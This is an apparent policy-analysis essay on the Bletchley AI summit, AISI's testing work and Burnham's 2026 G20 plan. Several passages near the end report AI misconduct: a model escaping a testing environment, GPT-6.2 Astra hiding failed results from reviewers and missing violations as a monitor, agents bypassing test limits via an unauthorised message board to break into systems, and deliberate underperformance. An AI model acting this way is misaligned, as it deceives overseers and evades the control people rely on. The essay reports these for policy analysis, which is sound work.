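After 2023, the people who told that story most loudly were seldom those who feared catastrophe. Responsible Statecraft reported that Marc Andreessen, who had listed existential risk among the enemies of technology, said that when he raised China in Washington, policymakers stopped talking about regulation and started talking about helping American companies win. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser in Donald Trump's White House, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". The Trump administration still spoke of a race but redefined winning as having the world run on American chips and software, a goal that doesn't depend on believing AI will be a decisive weapon. The claim that fear of catastrophe led to competition therefore fits some of Biden's officials quite well, but Trump's rather badly.

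The people behind the investment announcements of early 2025 had similar priorities. On 21 January, the day after Trump took office, OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle presented Stargate at the White House, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres over four years. OpenAI said the plan would secure American leadership, create jobs and support national security. At the Paris summit three weeks later, Macron announced €109 billion of investment in France, largely for industrial reasons, and Ursula von der Leyen announced a programme to mobilise €200 billion across the EU so that Europe could keep up.

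None of the three cited the technology's danger to justify the money. They had a more recent prompt in R1, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on the day of Trump's inauguration, although investors must have begun planning Stargate before then. David Sacks said R1 showed that "the race was very competitive". Public reasons may be incomplete, but the private ones on record don't support the charge against Bletchley either. Transformer quotes Axios reporters who said that every background conversation with Biden's senior officials "came back to China".

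### The contest to lead on safety

Sunak openly wanted AI safety to bring Britain prestige, and the ambition was not new. *From Turing to Tomorrow* recounts that in 2018 a Lords committee raised the idea of a British-led international summit, and that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic revived it when they met Sunak. Patrick Hinton (2023) noted in *The AI Safety Summit and Security*, published the day before delegates arrived, that people saw the event as an attempt to make Britain a technology hub and a leader in developing AI.

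If the UK's early focus led to harmful competition between states, we would expect governments to have withheld cooperation from each other's projects or built rival ones that did the same work worse. There was some rivalry. *Ethics and Responsible AI Deployment* (2023) describes signs that London and Washington were competing to lead on new rules, and notes that Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, used Britain's summit to announce a separate American institute. Raimondo and a British minister both denied any split. Newspapers also wrote that Biden had "upstaged" Sunak by publishing his executive order on the eve of the summit.

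Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, offered a kinder reading in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. He suggested that people in a more optimistic country would have said a smaller power's initiative had pushed a superpower into acting. The timing alone doesn't show which reading is right. Either way, the countries were competing over something useful. The contest produced a second testing institute, and within six months the two institutes had agreed to align how they evaluated models.

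Competition between states may have done more harm through the summits themselves. A host that wants credit for something of its own has a reason to change the subject, and South Korea, France and India each gave the event a new title. But that incentive comes from rotating the meeting among ambitious governments, and it would have existed even if the first summit had been about bias and jobs. The UK's focus on catastrophe had little to do with it.

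### Whether Bletchley opened a channel to China

The decision to invite China was controversial in Sunak's own party. Liz Truss, his predecessor as prime minister, publicly urged him to withdraw the invitation. Martin called the decision "a very big call" and presumed that Sunak had American consent. Martin accepted the objections to Beijing's use of AI for surveillance, but thought that principles could hardly be called global without China's signature, and that leaving China out would not slow its work on AI.

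China attended the summit and signed its declaration, so a year after the chip controls, it and the United States had both formally acknowledged the potential for catastrophic harm. But the second day's agreement on testing models covered only American technology companies and what Martin described as a "western subset" of the governments, which also included Japan, South Korea and Singapore. China was not part of that agreement and had no role in the testing.

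The same division continued afterwards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a paper on possible international institutions, credits China with "high-level and productive participation" in the summits. China also signed the Paris statement, which the United States and Britain declined to sign. But when the state testing institutes formed an international network in San Francisco in November 2024, the founding members included Kenya and Singapore but not China.

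Sunak's invitation to China did more to open a channel with Beijing than his choice of a narrow agenda. Rival governments find it easier to agree that nobody should lose control of an AI system than to agree about surveillance or free expression. But China also signed the broader statement in Paris, and the Bletchley Declaration itself mentions human rights, so Beijing would probably have signed at a summit with a wider agenda too.

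The main obstacles to a closer relationship have come from elsewhere. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the arms-race story reduces international initiatives to "toothless statements of principle", because governments that believe it will not accept anything that might slow them down. On this account, the race weakened what countries could agree at Bletchley, whereas the charge against Britain is that its focus on catastrophic risk sharpened the race. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 said the opening line of Trump's new AI Action Plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. In 2026, conservatives accused Senator Bernie Sanders of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials after he discussed cooperation with two Chinese scientists at the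 Capitol. Even so, Washington and Beijing were reportedly considering official talks on AI that year.

Andy Burnham now wants to use the channel again. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that he was presenting Britain as an "honest broker". The G20 includes China, which the founders of the institutes' network left out. Burnham told MPs on 30 November that Britain had no "monopoly on the wisdom" and would be convening others, according to the transcript Byrne published. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from the technology companies and a very tight timetable as obstacles. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The Prime Minister's Office did not specify which ones in its announcement, and extending the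 offer to Beijing would be a much bigger step than the 2023 invitation.

### AISI's defence partners

The most developed theory of how a focus on AI safety might divide states comes from international relations scholars, who call the process securitisation. A speaker presents something as a threat to the survival of something valued, usually the nation, and so justifies measures that ordinary politics would not allow. The political scientist Nathan Sears proposed extending this to all of humanity, so that governments would treat existential risks as urgently as national defence.

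Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, argued that governments learned to think about security during the Cold War and that this habit brings an "us-and-them" logic with it. They worried that a campaign to protect humanity could become the work of a small security elite, pursuing the interests of powerful states in humanity's name. They also distinguished threats, which are direct and looming, from risks, which may be distant and uncertain. A government that treats every risk as a threat, they argued, can justify emergency measures almost without limit. They cited Sunak's talks with the AI companies as a sign that existential risk had entered mainstream politics, but they wrote before the summit and were raising a concern rather than reporting a finding.

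Evidence that the UK's focus sharpened competition between states would include named adversaries, findings shared only with allies, and special powers. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 25 American statements by government agencies, technical organisations and the media, found the language of threats and the language of risks used together. Threat language emphasises concrete adversaries and supports extraordinary measures, while risk language favours prevention through normal regulation. The Bletchley Declaration uses risk language. It names no adversary, and its signatories include China, one of the most likely candidates.

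AISI had practical ties to the security services from the beginning. The taskforce's advisory board included the director of GCHQ, which made sense because the taskforce focused on biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the people who understand those dangers best mostly work for the state. The ties had become closer by February 2025, when ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) listed its partners. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence, worked with AISI to assess advanced models' "dual-use" scientific abilities, which have both civilian and military applications. AISI also worked with the National Cyber Security Centre and the Laboratory for AI Security Research, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

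Kyle named no hostile country in the letter. He told the institute to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed", which surely included Chinese models, since DeepSeek had released R1 a month earlier, but the reason he gave was that "a security risk is a security risk". He also kept loss of control on the list, citing Bengio's warning that danger might come from the models themselves. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) argues that Britain had moved away from safety to align with American priorities, and that both countries' institutes now dealt only with security risks. This is fair about bias, which Kyle explicitly excluded, but less fair about loss of control, which few people would have called a security matter before 2023.

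Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, thought that the partnership with Dstl showed the government moving towards using frontier AI in defence. She warned that such models have security holes and that adversaries could extract sensitive data used to train them. If AISI examined the models superficially "under the banner of security", it might declare them safe before they were ready. She wanted independent evaluation, insulated from partnerships with industry. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) similarly argues that the language of safety can be co-opted in ways that weaken the thresholds for acceptable risk.

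Khlaaf's warning about unreliable systems is serious, but the partnership is weak evidence for her reading of the government's intentions. Checking whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent is a different job from preparing a model for the battlefield, and Kyle described only the first. The work could easily expand from one to the other, since the same laboratory has an interest in both, and outsiders would struggle to notice because much of it is secret. Khlaaf's complaint is also mainly about safety within Britain's own forces. She mentioned heightened "AI race" dynamics as the setting for the partnership and did not accuse AISI of creating them.

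Britain also does not seem to have taught other governments to see AI this way. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the EU and China, attributes their differences to the distinct ways their institutions govern AI. The EU approaches AI security through rights and product checks, the United States through risk management that leaves industry plenty of room, and China through social stability, information control and technological self-reliance, all habits much older than the Bletchley summit.

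The clearest case of security concerns dividing states came in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department cut off all foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models. British researchers lost access along with Chinese ones. AISI had spent more than two years measuring the kind of hacking ability that alarmed American officials, so it had helped to establish that ability as a matter for security agencies. Others had too, and those officials would have seen the military value of a model that finds flaws in software without AISI's help.

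Of the three ways the British framing could have sharpened competition, the one through national security therefore has the most support. Concentrating on weapons and cyberattacks gave defence and intelligence bodies a natural place in AISI's work and made findings harder to share with China. A broader summit would have softened the effect only slightly, because those dangers would still have been on the agenda and the same agencies would have handled them. The contest for leadership was real but mostly harmless. American chip policy gives some support to the fear that warnings of catastrophe make governments race, but Britain's part in this is only plausible.

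## What did the framing achieve, and has it lasted?

AISI's ties to defence and intelligence bodies made its findings harder to share with China, but they also gave it knowledge that universities and most companies lack. The UK government argued in the institute's founding paper that only governments could run tests bearing on national security, because the testers would need "very sensitive knowledge".

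A state body with that kind of access is the main benefit supporters can trace to the focus on catastrophic risk. They can also point to the International AI Safety Report, the promises companies made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the similar institutes other governments set up. The disagreement is about how much difference these have made and whether something like them would have appeared anyway.

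### What AISI has done with its money

AISI is well funded by the standards of its field. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). That puts AISI's budget at about $80 million. By May 2024, less than a year after Hogarth found only one frontier AI researcher in the science department, AISI had more than 30 technical staff, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*.

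Cavanaugh and Camilleri praise AISI for recruiting people who could earn more in industry. They also credit AISI and the Bletchley summit with an "organic ecosystem" of British think tanks and testing firms that supports 12,500 jobs and adds more than £1 billion a year to the economy. This is too generous, because two of the organisations they name, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the company Faculty, are several years older than the summit.

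AISI had tested more than 30 frontier models by December 2025, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). When it finds a flaw, it tells the developer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it has found "dozens" of flaws before release, and Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that it had found "a large number", in an answer carried by Westminster Brief. Neither account ranks the flaws by severity or gives the share that companies fixed. Some secrecy is sensible, because describing an unfixed flaw would help attackers, but it means the public has to take AISI's most direct contribution to safety largely on trust.

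Ministers sometimes cite a much larger but separate figure of more than a thousand vulnerabilities. It comes from two pilots that used frontier models to find and fix possible weaknesses in the government's own computer systems, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

The clearest published sign of improvement is in safeguards. AISI's experts try to find a "universal jailbreak", a method that gets round a model's safety rules for many kinds of request. Computer Weekly reported that the time this took them rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. They still got past every system's safeguards. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) similarly reports that skilled attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each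 would have had about a 7% chance of success.

AISI can't take credit for all of this, because companies employ their own testers and have commercial reasons to prevent misuse. But a developer that expects an outside team to attack its model has an extra reason to prepare, and it can learn from AISI's reports where to start.

Most of the other results in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of its testing, are warnings. The length of some hacking tasks that models could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Models had also far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology. The AI Security Institute reported that the success rate on tests of the skills a model would need to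 copy itself rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, and that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when testers told them to. These tests measure what a model can do when asked, and are much weaker evidence of what it would do unprompted.

In July 2026 AISI warned that tests like its own could understate a model's danger when run on a low budget, because a model may do much better when testers let it use more computing power, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). AISI has an interest in arguing for a large budget, but its warning also means that a reassuring result from an underfunded institute is worth little.

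AISI and its American counterpart also tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, that July. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, writes that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the institutes' tests, and that it escaped from a testing environment in August. The institutes had found a weakness, but the model was already public and they had no authority over Moonshot.

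AISI's research grants, worth more than £15 million, are harder to judge because work on keeping AI under human direction can take years to show results. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI should not become a research funder, to avoid overstretching its technical staff, whom they consider its most critical asset.

AISI has also been slow to explain itself to Parliament. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026), as Byrne's committee was then called, complained to the institute's director that AISI had still not confirmed a meeting almost two months after the committee asked for one. Much of AISI's work depends on secrecy, so it should be quicker to meet MPs in private.

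### A shared account of the science

The governments at Bletchley agreed to support a report on the state of the science, which has outlasted the summit's other plans for joint research. Bengio's team published an interim version in May 2024, a full one in January 2025 and a second edition in February 2026. The AI Security Institute (AISI), which provides the secretariat, has said the report draws on experts from 30 countries, the UN and the EU. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists nine AISI staff in the secretariat, alongside colleagues from Bengio's institute in Quebec.

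A report like this can establish what experts agree on, but governments can still ignore it, as the organisers in Paris largely did. A minister has used it at least once. Kyle sent MPs the full version on 29 January 2025, with a letter that began with the government's plans for growth (Kyle, 2025). Four weeks later, in his letter about AISI's new name, he cited the report to justify the institute's continued work on loss of control. He might have kept that work going anyway, but the report gave him an authoritative source that didn't belong to a company or campaign group.

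Without Bletchley, governments would probably have waited longer for a shared assessment. The UN has since set up its own scientific panel on AI, so the idea did not depend on Britain. But the UN panel began work more than two years after Bengio's team, and it may find it harder to focus on the most capable models because it has to satisfy the whole UN membership.

### What companies promised in Seoul

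The second summit produced the most specific promises. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Mistral and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. Each promised that before the Paris summit it would publish a framework setting out what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. If it could not keep a model below that level, it was not to develop or release it. Governments also began discussing abilities they did not want any model to have, which AISI called "tomorrow's red lines".

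The idea came from the companies. Anthropic had published a framework of this type in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit, and OpenAI followed that December. The summits added a deadline and put pressure on companies that had done nothing. Several published their first frameworks within weeks of the Paris summit, which is hard to explain without the deadline.

Some companies fell short of their commitments. Mistral had no visible framework when the summit opened. Elon Musk's xAI published only a draft and then missed its own deadline for finishing it. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its promise because it released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a detailed account of the model's safety tests. Google said it was keeping its commitments. No official body was responsible for deciding who was right. Each company also set its own thresholds,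 so a company could meet the commitments with a weak framework.

Lawmakers have since made similar promises compulsory. A California law passed in September 2025 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the EU's code of practice for the most capable models asks for much the same. Both closely resemble the Seoul commitments, but they also resemble what Anthropic and OpenAI were already doing before Seoul. Seoul's most plausible contribution was to make such frameworks common among large developers, so that legislators could present a legal duty as something the industry had already accepted.

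### Institutes in other countries

Cavanaugh and Camilleri count bodies like AISI in ten other countries, including France and Japan, and write that Britain often helped set them up. AISI's most useful contribution abroad may be Inspect, software for testing AI models, which it released free in May 2024. Several other institutes now use it, as do independent evaluators, including some in the United States. Shared software makes it easier for one institute to repeat another's test and to see whether differences in the results come from the model or the method.

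The institutes vary a good deal. France's was mostly a joint programme of existing bodies, and the American one has survived on a small budget and under changing names. Their existence therefore shows that other governments followed AISI's example, but not that they can test a frontier model as thoroughly as AISI can.

The table compares these results with two alternatives: no summit, and a summit that gave present harms equal standing. The entries are judgements about what is most likely.

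| Result | With no summit | With a broader summit |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | A smaller testing unit, based on the companies' promise of access in June 2023 | Much the same institute, with more staff on bias and misinformation |
| International AI Safety Report | Nothing comparable until the UN panel | A similar report, with more on present harms |
| Seoul commitments | Frameworks at a few leading companies | Less certain, since thresholds suit severe risks best |
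| Institutes elsewhere | American and European bodies, fewer in other countries | Much the same network |

Most of these results depended more on holding a summit than on keeping its agenda narrow. The main exception is the Seoul commitments, which involved thresholds for withholding a model. A company can say that it won't release a model that could seriously help someone build a biological weapon, but it would find it much harder to name an unacceptable level of bias, because bias depends on how each customer uses the model. A broader agenda could still have included thresholds for catastrophic risks, but negotiators would have had less time to work on them.

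### From "Safety" to "Security"

On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended, Kyle announced AISI's new name at a security conference in Munich. The UK government's press release that day, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said "Security" would reflect the institute's focus on weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how the company's models could improve public services. Ten days later, Kyle told MPs that the new name met "public expectations" of such a body.

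Kyle also promised that AISI's work "won't change", but its work on society did. According to the same press release, AISI would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech", although its founding paper had included bias and privacy among the subjects for testing. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that AISI had even invited grant applications on these questions. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body in London, told Meyer that a whole range of harms might now go unaddressed.

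Kyle assured MPs that his department was dealing with bias in other ways, but these efforts were small. He pointed to its work on checking AI systems and to the Fairness Innovation Challenge, the £400,000 competition that the Lords had cited a year earlier as a sign of balance. Only weeks before Kyle gave this assurance, ministers had broken up the unit that ran the competition.

Kyle's promise held up better for frontier risk. That December, AISI published its results on self-replication and on models hiding their abilities. Meyer had thought AISI no longer seemed to be working on the possibility of AI running amok, which was a reasonable reading of the press release. Ian Hogarth, who still chaired the institute, said it had focused on security "from the start". That fairly describes its priorities but leaves out the work the institute was giving up.

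Meyer saw the change as part of a British strategy of aligning with Donald Trump. The wording supports him, because it ruled out regulating speech, which was never one of AISI's four areas of testing. Ministers had little reason to do this unless they had in mind critics like Ted Cruz, who had accused AISI and its partners of promoting censorship. Kyle also had domestic reasons. The government wanted AI to drive growth, and a security institute fits that aim better than one associated with doubts about the technology.

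The renaming was therefore a retreat on bias and, most likely, a way to protect the rest of AISI's work. It helped somewhat, since AISI and the American institute were still testing models together in July 2026, but it did not make AISI's access secure. That September the White House asked companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. AISI might have waited longer if it had still been called the AI Safety Institute, but the name might also have made no difference, because the dispute was over who should see the models first.

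### The return of the framing

Loss of control returned to ministers' plans before Burnham brought it wide attention. On 12 October 2026, the Cabinet Office announced that the government would consider extending its cyber security rules to protect against AI systems that evade human oversight. Officials were also planning for incidents involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments are used to. Narayan told developers that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. This was still only a request, and it was close to what companies had promised in Seoul.

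*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) was the warning that got the most attention. AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote it on 29 November, and Burnham had it published the next day. They were mainly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement, and considered it much closer than it had been a few months earlier. They wrote that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that they knew of no reliable evidence that these would work on much more capable systems. They concluded that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but called this conclusion "highly uncertain" (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

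Some of the evidence came from the companies. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) says Anthropic had reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. AISI could pass these figures on but had not audited them, and companies choose what to measure.

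AISI also ran its own tests, in which Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers. The model also missed known safety violations in 19% of the transcripts it reviewed, and in 51% when it could see the chain of thought, a model's written reasoning. These misses matter if companies hope to use AI to supervise AI. In 85% of runs the model suspected it was being tested, which makes all such results harder to interpret, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere.

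The letter came from people who had an interest in its message. De Zoete had advised Sunak on AI in 2023, so he was warning a Labour prime minister about a danger he had helped put on a Conservative prime minister's agenda. The directors also run a body that would grow if ministers took the danger seriously. But they stated their uncertainty plainly, and the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published the same day, noted reasons why progress might slow down as well as speed up.

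Burnham cited the letter before the Liaison Committee on 30 November and said the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He added that it was "not all doom" and that he did not wish to be alarmist, much as Sunak had done at the Royal Society. But Burnham gave loss of control far more prominence than Sunak, who had begun with weapons and terrorism and called loss of control the most unlikely of the dangers he described. Burnham made human control the main aim of Britain's year leading the G20, and put keeping AI from bad actors under the last of his four principles.

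He hopes to sign the Manchester Compact at the G20 leaders' summit in November 2027, though he acknowledged that the world could not wait that long to act. The compact would be based on the four principles he gave MPs. The Prime Minister's Office said that people must be able to step in when AI goes wrong and that developers must report incidents quickly. AISI is to publish proposed standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December. Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had already asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027.

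Burnham's office also pointed to £500 million in the latest Budget, on top of £200 million from the previous spending review. This money is for testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The office did not say how much AISI would get, so the total is a poor guide to how much ministers have raised spending on frontier risk.

### Responses to Burnham's plan

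The Manchester Compact's main problem, which also limited the Bletchley agreements, is that Britain needs other powers to cooperate. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on preventing a loss of control, but that it needs the support of the United States and China. ABC News contrasted Burnham's warning with Trump's priorities and noted that in September Trump had written that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He signed an accord with six companies that same month, so he is evidently willing to ask developers for promises, but that does not mean he would accept standards drafted by a British institute.

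Britain could fall back on working with other middle powers. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) reported in October that these countries increasingly saw a need to cooperate, and urged Britain to help. Such a group could usefully pool testing and jointly press companies for access. It could not do much to control how AI is built, because most frontier companies are American or Chinese.

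Other critics doubt that Britain has decided what it wants. Breese described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. In an October article for The House magazine, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026), Ros Taylor credited AISI with keeping Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments, but thought it was on a "delicate path" as demands for regulation grew louder.

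Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, called in September for pressure on AI companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately. Burnham's four principles, as his office described them, would make that process more visible and easier to interrupt, but none sets a limit on it.

### Whether events would have forced the same response

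*We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) responds to a joint statement by heads of state, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". That statement came two months before Burnham spoke to the committee. By then the G7 had discussed frontier risk at Evian, and Trump was about to sign his accord. Leaders with much weaker testing institutes, or none, had therefore become alarmed at least as early as Burnham. This is good evidence that events would have pushed a British prime minister towards the subject in 2026 whatever Sunak had done.

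Burnham's own account supports this. He told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly the importance of AI as an issue had grown since he took office in July. In her letter for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Onwurah described how, that month, OpenAI's agents got past their test limits by communicating through an unauthorised message board and broke into another company's systems. In the week before Burnham gave evidence, a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and he said the attackers had used AI tools.

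Burnham cited AISI's letter as a reason for his warning, but this is only weak evidence that the institute's advice changed his policy. If it did, he would almost certainly cite it, say with a probability of 0.9. If he had already made up his mind because of events, he would still be likely to cite it, say with a probability of 0.7, because any prime minister with an expert institute would rather quote it than the newspapers. With these invented figures, his citing the letter raises the probability that AISI changed his policy from an assumed 50% to only 56%.

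AISI's influence is easier to see in what Burnham could offer. Without such an institute, a prime minister could have given the same warning and called for the same compact, but he could not have promised technical standards within two weeks, lent other countries a team with three years' experience of testing frontier models, or checked much of what the companies told him. In May 2023 Sunak depended heavily on three company heads to understand the technology. Burnham telephoned two of those men the weekend before he gave evidence to MPs, but he also had test results from scientists who worked for him.

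Whether that leads to better policy depends on what has been holding governments back. In March 2026, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* argued that international AI governance had failed because of the "political economy of AI" rather than a lack of foresight, with the United States and China putting national advantage first. If that is right, more findings from AISI won't produce an agreement on their own. The paper advised preparing for a crisis and working out in advance how to use it.

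Founding an institute in 2023 was a sensible preparation of that kind. It takes time to recruit staff, gain the companies' trust and learn which tests are informative, and a government that started after the incidents of summer 2026 would have had little to show by November. Another British government might have built much the same institute after a broader summit, or a smaller institute without any summit. But if Britain had waited for the danger to become obvious, Burnham would have gone into the G20 with a warning and very little technical help to offer.
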